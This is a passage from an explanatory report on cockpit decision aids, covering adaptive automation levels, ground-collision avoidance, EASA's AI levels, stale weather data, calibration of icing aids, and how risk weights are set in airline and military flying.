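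In the project's example contract, the chaff task starts at level 5. If less than 30% of the chaff remains, the task may drop to level 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1. This gives the pilot a chance to save the last of the supply, under a condition the pilot has already agreed to. A display lists the current tasks with their active and permitted levels, which addresses part of the problem found in the 1994 experiment.

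PACT determines who acts, but not whether the pilot sees options or a direction. In the project's demonstration scenario, a fighter leaving its target meets two surface-to-air missiles and develops a fuel leak. Choosing a way home and evading the missile radar are both at level 2. The machine shows two routes home and recommends one, but it gives the pilot only a single manoeuvre for evading the radar. A designer therefore has to choose the form of the advice as well as the level of authority, and the time available affects both.

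The contracts can take effect in four ways. The pilot can rely on personal defaults, choose levels while planning the mission, or change them in flight by voice, touch screen or switches on the controls. The machine can also change the levels under rules the pilot has approved. To do this, it monitors the aircraft, its surroundings, the mission's progress, and the pilot's gaze, heart rate and brain activity.

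Later in the scenario, the pilot stares at the route display and does not respond to advice to consider dropping the external fuel tanks. The machine infers that stress has reduced the pilot's capacity. It raises the level for flares and electronic countermeasures from 3 to 4, so that they no longer need the pilot's consent, and lowers the level for missile-avoidance manoeuvres from 3 to 2 because fuel is short. It can make both changes at once because each function has its own level, rather than one setting for the whole cockpit.

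A test pilot successfully flew the main scenario several times for a demonstration in 2001. That shows the scheme could work, but one pilot flying a rehearsed mission cannot show that it would work better than a simpler system. The weakest part is probably the pilot monitoring. Taylor and colleagues were particularly concerned about spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses track of the aircraft's attitude or motion. It accounted for about a fifth of the US Air Force's most serious accidents between 1991 and 2000 and killed 60 people. Taylor's team considered it most dangerous when the pilot is unaware of it, but the pilot's brain activity and heart rate then look normal, so the machine has to rely on evidence other than the pilot's physical state, such as an unexplained loss of height.

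*Adaptive Automation and the Third Pilot*, a chapter on airliners, also starts from the state of the crew but rejects letting the system change who is in control by itself. It proposes that the two pilots, the automation and an assistant called the Third Pilot share control as partners. This avoids sudden transfers of authority, but someone still has to make the final decision when the partners disagree and time is short.

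### When the aircraft acts

Automatic ground-collision avoidance is at the far end of the scale. US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried it since 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It waits until almost the last moment when recovery is possible, so that it does not interfere with a pilot flying low on purpose. The pilot can override it.

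By 2019 the system had been credited with saving seven F-16s and eight pilots, and the total has grown since. Counting a save requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered unaided, which is often easy, for example when the pilot was unconscious. No other system in this section has a comparable record.

Zenyuh and colleagues proposed a similar rule in 1994. The machine must never seize control from the pilot, except to save the pilot's life when impact with the ground is imminent and the recovery is beyond the pilot's physical and mental abilities. The F-16's system works without that last condition. It does not have to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking at a map, because waiting until the last moment already gives a capable pilot every chance to act first.

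The switch is much easier to get right here than in the Cognitive Cockpit because the trigger is geometric, the correct action is nearly always the same, and no pilot wants to hit the ground. As with ACAS X, the designers could settle the values in advance. The record is therefore good evidence for giving a machine authority to act in one narrow, well-defined emergency, but weak evidence about machines that judge when a pilot is too busy to choose between routes.

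### An AI agent in a fighter

In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew its Gripen E fighter with Centaur, an AI agent made by the German company Helsing. Over three flights, the pilot on board handed control to the agent but could take it back. The agent flew the aircraft through simulated long-range combat and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight, the opponent was another real Gripen.

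Broadly, the pilot decided when the agent would fly and whether to fire, and the agent decided how to manoeuvre. On the PACT scale, manoeuvring was close to level 5 and firing was at level 2, where the pilot received a direction and carried it out. Like the British contracts, this division gave different tasks different levels. But because the pilot chose when to hand over control, the flights tested adaptable automation and did not settle whether an agent should take control on its own judgement.

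### How European rules treat the change from advising to acting

EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, also lists a Level 0, below Level 1 (assistance), Level 2 (cooperation) and Level 3 (advanced automation). Level 0 covers AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with the user or being linked to a decision. A system moves from Level 1 to Level 2 when it makes decisions or takes actions automatically, under human oversight, instead of only supporting a person's decisions and actions.

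The at-call and advisory levels of PACT would fall under EASA's Level 1. Direct support and automatic action would fall under Level 2, because the machine acts unless the pilot stops it. A chaff contract that drops from automatic to advisory would therefore move from Level 2 to Level 1 in mid-flight. A manufacturer would presumably have to meet the requirements for the highest level a task can reach and show that the pilot can follow the change. EASA warns in its paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

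The rules are unfinished. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, open for comment for three months and intended to prepare for AI assistance and human-AI teams. The proposal contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026, EASA published a draft third issue of its technical guidance, which extends to Level 3, and took comments until 12 August.

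In September 2026, EASA was still presenting NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. Ryan (2026) reported that month in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. A manufacturer designing an assistant that changes its own level of authority can therefore consult detailed guidance and draft specifications, but there is no final European standard to design to yet.

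## How far the machine's data and stated confidence can be relied on

If a machine switches to directions when time is short, the pilot has the least chance to check the data behind them. Options and status displays leave more time for checking, but they draw on the same data. Any of this advice can mislead if inputs are wrong, out of date or missing, or if the model turns good inputs into badly calibrated probabilities. These faults need different remedies. A newer weather report corrects outdated data, and a second sensor can supply missing data, but neither fixes an overconfident model.

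### Old data with a recent time stamp

Many pilots in the United States see weather on a display that combines images from a network of ground radars called NEXRAD. The age shown on the display is the time since a computer assembled the combined image, which happens after the radars scan the sky. In a safety alert reported by General Aviation News (2012), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, warned that the weather is always older than the age shown, in extreme cases by up to 20 minutes.

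AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes one of two fatal accidents that the NTSB cited. A private aircraft broke up in a developing rain shower, killing the pilot and four passengers. The pilot's last three radar images should each have shown an age of one minute, but the conditions in them were six, seven and almost eight minutes old. A storm moving at 30 knots covers half a nautical mile in one minute and four miles in eight, so a pilot who planned to pass five miles ahead of it using an eight-minute-old image would pass only about one mile ahead.

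Knowing about the delay in NEXRAD weather data does not always protect pilots. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* says all current pilots probably know about it, yet some with NEXRAD on board still fly into thunderstorms. The column reports 13 NEXRAD-related accidents in the NTSB's database.

An electronic crew member could make this worse by turning an old picture into a precise number. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.03 that a route will meet the storm, and this is correct if the picture is as recent as it looks. Suppose also that one picture in five is old enough to raise the probability to 0.3. The actual risk is then

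0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.084

which is nearly three times the figure on the screen. A better storm model might refine 0.03 to 0.031, but the larger error would remain. The system could allow for old pictures itself, though only if it had the true age of each scan or its designers knew how often the displayed age was wrong.

### Missing data

In a paper in Taylor and Reising's Cambridge proceedings, Raeth, James Noyes and Anthony Montecalvo proposed a way to handle missing data. Their scheme has two parts. The first uses sensor readings to determine which conditions hold, such as the failure of both generators. The second compares those conditions with a set of rules to find which actions apply, subject to the crew's consent.

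A condition can depend on a sequence of readings. For example, the scheme recognises a blinking master caution light when the signal goes high, low, high and low again, and drops the condition only when the signal stays high or stays low for long enough. If the sensor fails while the light is blinking, the readings that would end the condition never arrive, so the software will keep treating the light as blinking unless it marks the condition as unknown.

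Each rule has a list of criteria that must all be true before its action applies. A failed sensor can leave some of them unknown. If any of the remaining criteria is false, the action does not apply, regardless of the missing data. If all the remaining criteria are true, the system cannot determine whether the action applies, so it reports a "possible action".

Take an invented rule for diverting after an electrical failure. It has five criteria:

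- the main generator has failed
- the backup generator has failed
- the battery will last less than 30 minutes
- there is an airport within 20 minutes' flight
- the weather there is good enough for landing

If the weather link is down and the other four criteria are true, diverting is a possible action. Raeth and colleagues suggested attaching a "confidence ratio" to it:

unknown criteria ÷ all criteria = 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2

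Despite its name, this ratio falls as the system's knowledge improves. It is 0 when the system has a value for every criterion and 1 when it has none. A pilot who took a low ratio to mean low confidence would trust a rule that scored 0.8, with one in five criteria confirmed, more than a diversion that scored 0.2, with four in five confirmed.

Subtracting the ratio from 1 would give a number that rises as more criteria are known, but it would still not be a probability. Since the other four criteria are true, the chance that the rule applies is the chance that the weather is good enough. That might be 0.95 at an airport with reliably clear skies and 0.3 at one with persistent fog. The ratio is 0.2 at both, because it counts the missing criteria regardless of how likely each is to be true. It also depends on how the rule's author divided up the criteria. If the author had listed visibility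 and wind separately, two of six would be unknown and the ratio would be 0.33, even for the same flight.

The ratio covers only missing data. A sensor stuck at a plausible reading still supplies a value, so the ratio stays at 0 and the action looks fully supported.

The possible action is probably the more useful part of the proposal. A simpler program might treat the missing weather as bad and display nothing, or treat it as good and direct the pilot to divert. A possible action shows the pilot that something remains to be checked. If the system also named the missing criterion, the crew could ask for the weather by radio.

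Inputs that designers never provided are harder to notice. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes an airliner that crashed in icing conditions at Roselawn, Indiana, in October 1994. Its flight recorder stored 96 kinds of measurement, many relevant to the accident, but the crew received none of this information in time to help. In a survey by the same research programme, 93% of the 386 pilots who replied said they relied mainly on sight to detect ice, but pilots cannot always see the tail, especially at night.

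The effect of ice on an aircraft depends on the ice's shape and location as well as its thickness. A correct, current measurement of thickness alone could still fail the test of data validity, because it would not support a conclusion about how the aircraft will fly.

### Good data and a badly calibrated model

Bragg's team wanted to use the whole aircraft as an ice sensor, with neural networks inferring the effect of ice from changes in how the aircraft flew. But other things can cause similar changes. In simulations, a microburst (a violent local downdraught) changed the airspeed much faster than ice did, so software should be able to tell them apart. Long atmospheric waves, 8 to 24 kilometres from crest to crest, were harder to distinguish from ice because their downdraughts can cause a similar loss of performance. The model could then wrongly attribute to ice a loss that the sensors had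 measured correctly.

A model can also lose its calibration when it moves to a new setting. Suppose engineers develop a detector on flights where ice affects the wing and the tail equally often, and its probabilities there are accurate. When it gives a probability of 0.8 for tail ice, its readings are four times as likely with tail ice as with wing ice. An airline then uses it where only one icing encounter in ten affects the tail. By Bayes' rule, the odds of tail ice become

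(1/9) × 4 = 4/9

which is a probability of about 0.31. The detector still displays 0.8, because nothing in its sensors or software has changed. A certificate of good calibration therefore applies only to conditions like those of the test.

Finding such a fault takes many cases. Suppose, as in the earlier fog example, that a system gives a probability of 0.2 for a closed runway when the true figure is 0.4. After ten forecasts of 0.2, the runway might have closed four times. Even if the system were perfectly calibrated, four or more closures would occur about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a fault. Twenty closures in 50 forecasts would be convincing, because a calibrated system would have that many or more only about once in 1,000 sets of 50. A busy airline might collect 50 such forecasts in one foggy season, but a single pilot might need years. Real flights could never supply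 enough near-collisions to check each stated probability, which is partly why the developers of ACAS X relied heavily on simulation.

### Wrong advice about ice

Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, mentioned earlier for its status and command displays, measured how wrong advice affects pilots. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can each cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite, so a pilot who confuses the two makes the stall worse. The pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tail stall by pulling back and reducing the flaps.

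The 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Ice formed on the wing in eight of these, on the tail in eight and nowhere in four. The status display showed where the ice was, and both displays were right 70% of the time. Bragg and colleagues report how often pilots stalled, with the two displays combined:

| Advice | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30.00% |
| Accurate | 18.08% |
| Inaccurate | 88.89% |

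Accurate advice cut stalls by about two-fifths, but inaccurate advice nearly tripled them. The simulator reproduced the shaking that icing causes in the airframe or the controls, so pilots had physical evidence that could contradict the display. If they had ignored the display whenever it was wrong, their stall rate would have stayed near 30%. The increase is hard to explain without automation bias, although wrong advice might also distract a pilot who doesn't follow it.

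The overall effect depends on how often the advice is wrong. At 70% accuracy the expected stall rate is

0.7 × 18.08% + 0.3 × 88.89% ≈ 39.3%

which is worse than having no advice at all. On these figures, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time just to match unaided pilots. This assumes that pilots would react to each piece of advice in the same way whatever the aid's general accuracy. In practice they might follow a more reliable aid more readily, including when it was wrong, and that would push the threshold higher.

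Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong advice did the most harm when the display gave commands and when the pilot was unfamiliar with the type of icing. A pilot who reads "tail ice" can compare it with how the controls feel, but one who reads "reduce flaps" must first work out that the system has diagnosed tail ice, while flying close to the ground.

Crocoll and Coury had found a similar difference in 1990, in an air-defence task where people had to identify aircraft. Some received information about the target's status and others received a recommendation. The aid's errors did more harm when it gave a recommendation. Finding a similar difference in such a different task makes it less likely that the icing result was specific to stalls or to one simulator.

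### How accurate a direction has to be

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A simple calculation with the invented success rates below suggests that this standard is too strict.

| What the pilot receives | Success when the system is right | Success when the system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 95% | 30% |
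| Status information | 88% | 60% |

If the system is right in a proportion *a* of cases, the overall success rates, in per cent, are

direction: 95a + 30(1 − a) = 30 + 65a

status information: 88a + 60(1 − a) = 60 + 28a

These are equal when a = 30/37, or about 0.81. Above 81% accuracy the direction is better, and below it the status information is. At 70% accuracy, directions succeed 75.5% of the time and status information 79.6%. At 90% the figures are 88.5% and 85.2%. (The 83% from the icing experiment is a different threshold, because it compares advice with no advice.)

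The threshold is high because a right direction improves the pilot's chances by only 7 percentage points, while a wrong one reduces them by 30. The system therefore has to be right a little over four times as often as it is wrong. This calculation treats every failure as equally bad, so the required accuracy is higher if failures caused by wrong directions are likely to be worse than others.

Time pressure can reverse the result. If a pilot has only seconds, correct status information might lead to success 50% of the time and incorrect information 25%. Directions would then be better at any level of accuracy, provided they still succeeded at the rates in the table. Bragg and colleagues took a similar view in light of the icing work. They thought a command display may be preferable for an urgent problem such as a stall, even if it is sometimes wrong, and a status display when the pilot has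 more time or a wrong action would have very severe consequences. These conditions can conflict, since a stall on approach is urgent and a wrong recovery may be fatal.

### Telling pilots how confident the system is

A pilot who is told that an aid is right 70% of the time has a calibrated figure, but because it is the same for every approach, it doesn't help the pilot decide whether to believe the aid on a particular one. The naval operators described earlier similarly had a sense of how often their system was wrong, but not of when it was wrong.

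McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether more specific information about a system's reliability would help pilots. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network icing aid. One group learned only the system's overall reliability, while the other saw a continually updated indication of the system's confidence in its own performance.

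The pilots who saw the system's updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the system's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. Reversals matter because wing and tail stalls require such different recoveries. When a recovery fails, the pilot must decide whether to continue it or conclude that the diagnosis was wrong. If the aid reported low confidence in its diagnosis, the pilot has a good reason to try the other recovery.

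McGuirl and Sarter's experiment is good evidence for showing pilots the aid's current confidence, since it measured how pilots flew as well as what they believed. But both groups had the aid, so the experiment does not establish that an unreliable aid with a confidence display is better than no aid.

The invented success rates can show how such information might help. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time in half of its cases and 50% of the time in the other half, or 70% overall. Giving directions in every case would succeed 75.5% of the time, and giving status information in every case would succeed 79.6% of the time. Giving directions in the more reliable half and status information in the other half would succeed about 81.3% of the time.

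That small advantage depends on the system identifying the cases in which it is likely to be right. If it were right in only 75% of the cases where it claimed 90%, directions would succeed in about 79% of those cases and status information in 81%. Switching to directions whenever the system was confident would then do more harm than good. A system that uses its confidence to choose between directions and status information needs better calibration than one that always gives status information, because a miscalibrated figure affects both what the pilot reads and whether the pilot sees the evidence behind it.

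### When two weather sources disagree

Pilots often have a second source that could reveal a fault in the first. Bliss, Fallon and colleagues studied how airline crews behaved when two such sources conflicted in *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather* (2005). Two-person crews flew a desktop simulator from New York to Miami and back, with three possible storms on each leg. At 160, 80, 40 and 20 nautical miles from each storm, the crew saw images from the aircraft's own radar and from NEXRAD. For some storms both images showed bad weather, and for others only one did. The crew then said whether they would change course, but the simulated aircraft stayed on its route.

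Two airline captains had decided the best answer for each case, putting safety first, then passengers' comfort, then economy. The 12 crews in the analysis made 288 decisions. They chose to deviate in 189 of these and agreed with the captains' answer in 171 (59%).

The crews' confidence that a storm was real averaged 92 out of 100 when both displays showed it and 68 when only NEXRAD did. They trusted the onboard radar more than NEXRAD, perhaps because it was familiar and its sensor was on their own aircraft. They also tended to trust whichever display showed bad weather over the one that did not. This is cautious, but it means that crews are likely to believe a false storm on either display.

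Bliss and colleagues concluded that confidence in the onboard radar led crews to some wrong decisions when only NEXRAD showed the storm. But in their statistical analysis, compared with cases where both displays showed a storm, the odds of a correct decision were about four times as high when only NEXRAD showed one and about half as high when only the onboard radar did. Trust in the onboard radar may therefore have done more harm in the latter case, by sending crews around storms they could have flown past.

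The crews' confidence in their decisions was also much higher than their accuracy. Only 59% of the decisions were correct, but confidence averaged 93 out of 100 when both displays showed the storm, 90 when only the onboard radar did and 87 when only NEXRAD did. The comparison is rough because a rating out of 100 is not exactly a probability, and a crew that misjudged a storm at 160 miles often repeated the mistake closer in. Some of the errors would only have wasted fuel or made the flight less comfortable. Still, a gap of about 30 points suggests that pilots' confidence is not a dependable check on a machine's.

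Discussing the weather did not clearly help either. When raters judged that a crew had talked about it a lot, the odds of a correct decision were about half as high. The most likely reason is that hard cases prompted more talk, but the experiment could not separate this from any effect of the talk itself.

A system that merged onboard radar and NEXRAD into one number would hide their disagreements, which are a useful warning. If the onboard radar gives a probability of 0.9 and NEXRAD gives 0.1, the average of 0.5 looks like a moderate risk, even though at least one source must be badly wrong or out of date. A pilot who sees the conflict can look for a cause, such as a NEXRAD image ten minutes older than the onboard one. The sources also differ in coverage, since NEXRAD shows the whole storm and its surroundings while the onboard radar shows only the area ahead.

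### Trust and reliance in recent research

Information about a system's confidence helps only if it changes what people do, and what people say about their trust can be a poor guide to their behavior. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of people using AI advice, none of them in aviation. It concludes that when people said they trusted the AI less after it made mistakes, their reliance on its advice did not consistently fall by as much.

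That conclusion rests mainly on one experiment, the only one of the six studies that deliberately exposed people to AI errors, but it fits Riley's finding that some airline pilots left failing automation switched on. Fike and colleagues also found that none of the six studies had formally analysed calibration, for instance by checking how well stated probabilities matched outcomes. They recommended displays of calibrated confidence and prompts that draw attention to disagreement, but said researchers still need to test how these affect reliance under realistic pressure.

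Raeth and colleagues used an equation by John Lee and Neville Moray that predicts an operator's trust from the machine's performance and faults. In the equation, one percentage point of error lowers trust at once by 0.74 points, whereas one point of lost performance lowers it by 0.06. Such an equation may predict well how pilots will rate a system after a fault, but a lower rating does not necessarily mean they will stop obeying it. This is a problem for anyone who evaluates a cockpit aid by questionnaire.

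Recent work also complicates the preference for status displays. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that people examined additional information more closely when they had no recommendation, presumably because they expected it to be more valuable, but it improved their performance only when it came with a recommendation. This is compatible with the icing experiment, which was about the damage done by wrong advice, but it suggests that replacing a recommendation with more data may not help pilots. Giving them a recommendation along with the evidence needed to check it may work better, if they have time to read both.

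With enough feedback, people can learn to discount a machine that is consistently overconfident, but pilots will often lack that feedback. A captain who diverts because fog is forecast may never learn whether the original runway closed. The airline can check the airport's records, compare the outcome with the probability the system gave, and repeat this across its whole fleet. It could then have the system corrected, or at least tell its pilots, for example, that events given a probability of 0.2 have been happening 40% of the time.

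## Who decides how much risk to accept, and how that changes in flight

A pilot cannot choose where to land from probabilities alone, even perfectly calibrated ones, because somebody still has to judge how bad each outcome would be. An electronic crew member leaves that judgement to the pilot when it gives options with their odds, but when it gives a direction, its designer, the airline or a commander has already made the judgement.

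### One diversion and two sets of weights

Suppose an airliner develops a fault that may get worse. Airport A is near, but its runway is short, and the aircraft has a 2% chance of running off the end. Airport B has a long runway but is farther away, with a 0.3% chance that the fault becomes serious before the aircraft arrives. These figures are invented, and an overrun counts as a loss of 1.

One captain thinks a serious fault in the air is 10 times as bad as an overrun. The expected loss is then 0.02 for A and 10 × 0.003 = 0.03 for B, so A is better. Another captain thinks it is only 4 times as bad, which reduces B's expected loss to 0.012 and makes B better. The two captains agree on every probability but choose different airports. A system that directs the crew to divert to A is using a weighting like the first captain's.

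If a serious fault is *w* times as bad as an overrun and has a probability *p*, A is better whenever

w × p > 0.02

When *p* is 0.3%, the choice changes at a *w* of about 6.7. A captain who knows this only needs to judge whether a serious fault is more or less than about seven times as bad as an overrun, rather than choose an exact weight.

Now suppose the fault grows until the risk on the way to B is 0.6%.

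| Risk on the way to B | Weight of a serious fault | Expected loss, A | Expected loss, B | Better airport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | A |
| 0.3% | 4 | 0.02 | 0.012 | B |
| 0.6% | 10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | A |
| 0.6% | 4 | 0.02 | 0.024 | A |

Both captains would now choose A, so neither loses anything if the AI directs them there, and both save the time of comparing options.

### When a direction is safe

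The example suggests that a direction is safest when the best action stays the same across all reasonable weights and all plausible errors in the probabilities. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. When the estimated risk on the way to B is 0.6%, the captain who uses a weight of 4 prefers A by only 0.004, and would prefer B if the true risk were 0.45%.

The next table applies the rule to weights between 4 and 10. It gives the range of B's estimated risk in which a single direction would suit everyone.

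| Possible error in each probability | Direct to B if its risk is below | Direct to A if B's risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Up to 1.2 times too high or too low | 0.14% | 0.72% |
| Up to twice too high or too low | 0.05% | 2% |

Between the two limits, the better airport depends on whose weights are used or on which way the probabilities are wrong, so the system should offer both airports. If the probabilities can be wrong by up to a factor of two, the upper limit is 40 times the lower one. If the captains agreed on the weights but these errors remained, it would still be 16 times the lower one. In this example, better calibration would therefore do more to make directions safe than agreement on the weights.

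The rule is too strict when time is short, because the delay from comparing options can itself add to the expected loss. In the original case, with a risk of 0.3%, directing the second captain to A raises the expected loss by 0.008 by that captain's own weights. Directing the first captain to B raises it by 0.01. If two minutes of thought would add more than 0.01 to the expected loss at either airport, both captains would do better to immediately follow whichever direction they received. ACAS X, with its table of penalties fixed in advance, works in conditions where delay nearly always does more harm than a disagreement over weights.

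The captain may also run out of time to choose without noticing. While the captain compares the airports, the aircraft may be flying towards B and away from A. Eventually B becomes the nearer airport, and if the system is still waiting for an answer, it has in effect chosen B. It would help to tell the captain how long the choice will stay open and which airport the system will recommend if the captain has not decided by then.

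That requires an estimate of the time left. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, suggested that cockpit aids could predict how long a battery or the fuel would last, or when a storm would arrive, but they expected this to be difficult because so much depends on context. Pilots or a system can estimate the time left fairly well for a slow fuel leak, but may not be able to for a cargo fire. If the estimate is poor, a cautious system would give its direction early, even though the captain might have had time to think.

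### What airline pilots mean by risk

Describing a decision with two outcomes and one weight simplifies it greatly. In *Risk Perception*, Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002) asked pilots at a major US airline what came to mind when they thought about risk in their work. 79% of the answers concerned physical safety and 16% concerned their careers. But they said delays, costs and professional consequences played a part in their daily decisions more often than physical danger did.

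One decision can involve several kinds of risk. Orasanu and colleagues describe a late flight from Washington whose crew discovered, after leaving the gate and with the airport's curfew approaching, that they had 185 passengers and 184 seats. Putting the extra passenger in a flight attendant's folding seat would let everyone leave, but it would be less safe and would break the rules. Going back might mean hotel rooms for everyone on board. An expected-loss calculation would need a weight for each of these risks, and the pilots had probably never had to state one.

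Airlines influence these weights without setting them openly, even when the pilot does the weighing. Orasanu and colleagues say that companies do not tell pilots to cut safety corners, but pilots know about the financial pressure and want to support their employer. Pilots also notice what the company rewards and what it punishes. In Zhang and colleagues' study of a diversion assistant, some pilots asked for the company's preferences while choosing an airport.

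Orasanu and colleagues also gave pilots two hypothetical flights and asked them to think aloud. In one, the flight was already four hours late and there was a chance of windshear (a sudden change of wind) on take-off. In the other, it was Christmas Eve, bad weather was delaying the approach and a curfew was near. In the first case 64% of pilots chose to take off, and in the second 66% chose to divert. Nine in ten of those who took the riskier course added precautions, such as using full power or picking a closer alternative airport.

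Only 41% of the pilots were consistently cautious or consistently bold across the two cases. That figure alone is weaker evidence of unstable attitudes to risk than it seems, because the second case made pilots more cautious in general. Even if each pilot's boldness had been perfectly stable, at most 70% could have made the same kind of choice twice. If the two choices had been unrelated, about 46% would have done so. The actual result is close to that, which suggests that a pilot's choice in one case barely predicted the choice in the other.

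In the recordings, pilots who took off and pilots who waited looked at the same reports of lost airspeed. Some thought the falling figures meant conditions were improving, while others thought the variation meant the wind was becoming unpredictable. Orasanu and colleagues concluded that the choices reflected different assessments of the danger more than different personalities. If so, much of the inconsistency came from pilots estimating the probabilities differently. A well-calibrated system could reduce it by giving every pilot the same odds while leaving the decision to them.

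### Pressing on with a plan

Pilots' judgement of risk can also change during a flight in ways they would not endorse beforehand. The NTSB reviewed 37 airline accidents in which the crew's behaviour was a cause and found tactical decision errors in 25. According to Orasanu and colleagues, about three-quarters of these errors were decisions to continue the original plan despite signs that conditions had changed. They also cite MIT research in which pilots became more likely to fly through thunderstorms, instead of around them, as they neared the airport.

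The accident figures do not establish how often pilots continue in similar conditions and land safely. Orasanu and Martin warn that people tend to call a decision an error because it turned out badly. They propose four possible reasons for pressing on:

- The signs of change are ambiguous.
- The crew underestimates the risk, perhaps because the same decision has worked before.
- Safety conflicts with punctuality or with pressure from colleagues.
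- The crew does not think through the consequences, especially under stress.

More accurate odds would help with the second reason and perhaps the first. The conflict between goals is about how much weight each goal gets, which may depend on how the pilot sees the choice. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains but seek it when choosing between losses. In the earlier fog example, with the probability of a closed runway doubled to 0.4, diverting was a certain loss of 15 and continuing an expected loss of 20. A pilot who regards arriving on time as normal sees a choice between a sure loss and a 60% chance of losing nothing, and may take the gamble. Orasanu and Martin raise this only as a possibility.

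*Why pilots sometimes persist when it's safer to stop* (Singh, 2026) summarises a review of research on "cognitive lockup", the tendency to stay with a task when a more important one appears. It often occurs on final approach, when the workload is high and the landing feels close. Singh attributes it to ordinary causes such as the desire to finish a task and the habit of treating a go-around (breaking off the landing to try again) as a failure.

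This is a good argument for weights that stay fixed as the runway gets closer, so that an overrun valued at 1 in the cruise is still valued at 1 on final approach. But Singh's example also shows the limits of directions. Airline procedures already direct pilots to go around if an approach is unstable, and pilots who know the rule sometimes continue anyway. A spoken direction at the right moment might work where a written one fails, but the pilot would be just as reluctant to go around. Singh recommends making shrinking safety margins more visible, practising the switch between tasks, and describing go-arounds in more positive terms.

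Orasanu and Martin propose that aids should present the options, the constraints and the likelihood of each outcome, and prompt crews to consider the disadvantages of their chosen course. They also warn that pilots may respond to new equipment by using up the extra safety it provides, as some motorists may have driven faster once they wore seat belts. A captain who trusts the odds on the screen might accept a short runway they would previously have ruled out. The weights an airline observes before installing a system may therefore differ from those its pilots use afterwards.

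### Whose losses count

The pilot is often one of several people with an interest in the decision. *Collaborative Decision-Making and Optimal Utilization of Pathfinding Flights during Convective Weather* (2026) models the choice of a pathfinder, the flight that tries a route first in stormy weather so that others can follow. The model gives the flight, the air traffic controller and the airline's dispatcher different measures of value. The probability that flight *i* accepts an offer to go first is

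P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βU))

where U is the value of the offer to that flight and β determines how strongly the flight responds to it. If βU is 0, the flight is equally likely to accept or refuse. If it is 2, the probability of acceptance is about 0.88.

The controller in the model looks for the flight that would do most to reduce delays across the whole system, allowing for the chance of a refusal. The dispatcher also considers problems for the airline, such as a crew close to its legal limit on working hours or a delay to the aircraft's next flight. All three face the same storm, but a system that weighed losses as the controller does could direct a different aircraft towards it than one that weighed them as the dispatcher does. A pilot who receives only the direction cannot tell whose interests it serves.

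Manufacturers also have a stake in how much risk a system accepts. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), which is about AI agents in general, asks whether a system should adopt its user's attitude to risk and what limits society and its developers should place on it. A reckless system can expose its developer to legal and moral liability. In aviation, this may lead manufacturers to make systems too cautious, since they might share the blame for an accident but would not pay for an unnecessary diversion. An airline buying a system that gives directions should therefore ask to see how much weight it gives to safety and to the expense of avoiding risk.

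### How air forces set acceptable risk

In military flying, unlike in the airline examples, the mission may be worth a considerable risk. Vertical Aviation International's *Warranted risk* points out that traditional risk management considers only the probability and severity of harm. A commercial crew can reduce a high risk or refuse it. For military and public safety flights, the article suggests that operators should also consider the type of mission. An expected-loss calculation counts the value of a rescue as the loss from turning back.

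The US Department of the Air Force's *Risk Management* (2026) tells personnel to accept risk only when the benefit significantly outweighs the potential loss. Its sample matrix combines four levels of severity with five of probability to give a risk level from low to extremely high. For example, an outcome that seldom happens is a high risk if it is catastrophic and a medium risk if it is critical. The higher the level, the more senior the person who must accept it. The department sets no single standard for which rank can accept which level, because its units do such different work.

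Air Force Special Operations Command's *Tactical Ground Operations Risk Management* (2023) sets out who can accept each level of risk in ground operations, but does not cover flying. A major can accept a low risk, a lieutenant colonel a medium one, a colonel a high one and a general an extremely high one. Commanders set a risk tolerance for each mission unless a higher command has already done so, and must refer the decision upwards if the remaining risk exceeds the higher command's limit.

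Air Force Global Strike Command, the Air Force's bomber command, gives crews a worksheet that adds up a flight's risks, including fatigue. A crew member who will have been awake for less than 17 hours at landing counts as a low risk, and one awake for more than 24 hours as a high risk. The total determines who must approve the flight, but according to the command's *Aviation Risk Management* (2022), it is not a "go/no-go" value and does not replace judgement.

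Britain's rules contain a more explicit weighting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ownership and Management of Operating Risk (Risk to Life)* puts the death of one member of the public in the same category, "catastrophic", as the deaths of three or more defence staff taking part in the activity. One or two staff deaths are "critical". A route planner for military aircraft would need a similar judgement about whose lives to protect most in order to compare a path over a town with a path past a missile site.

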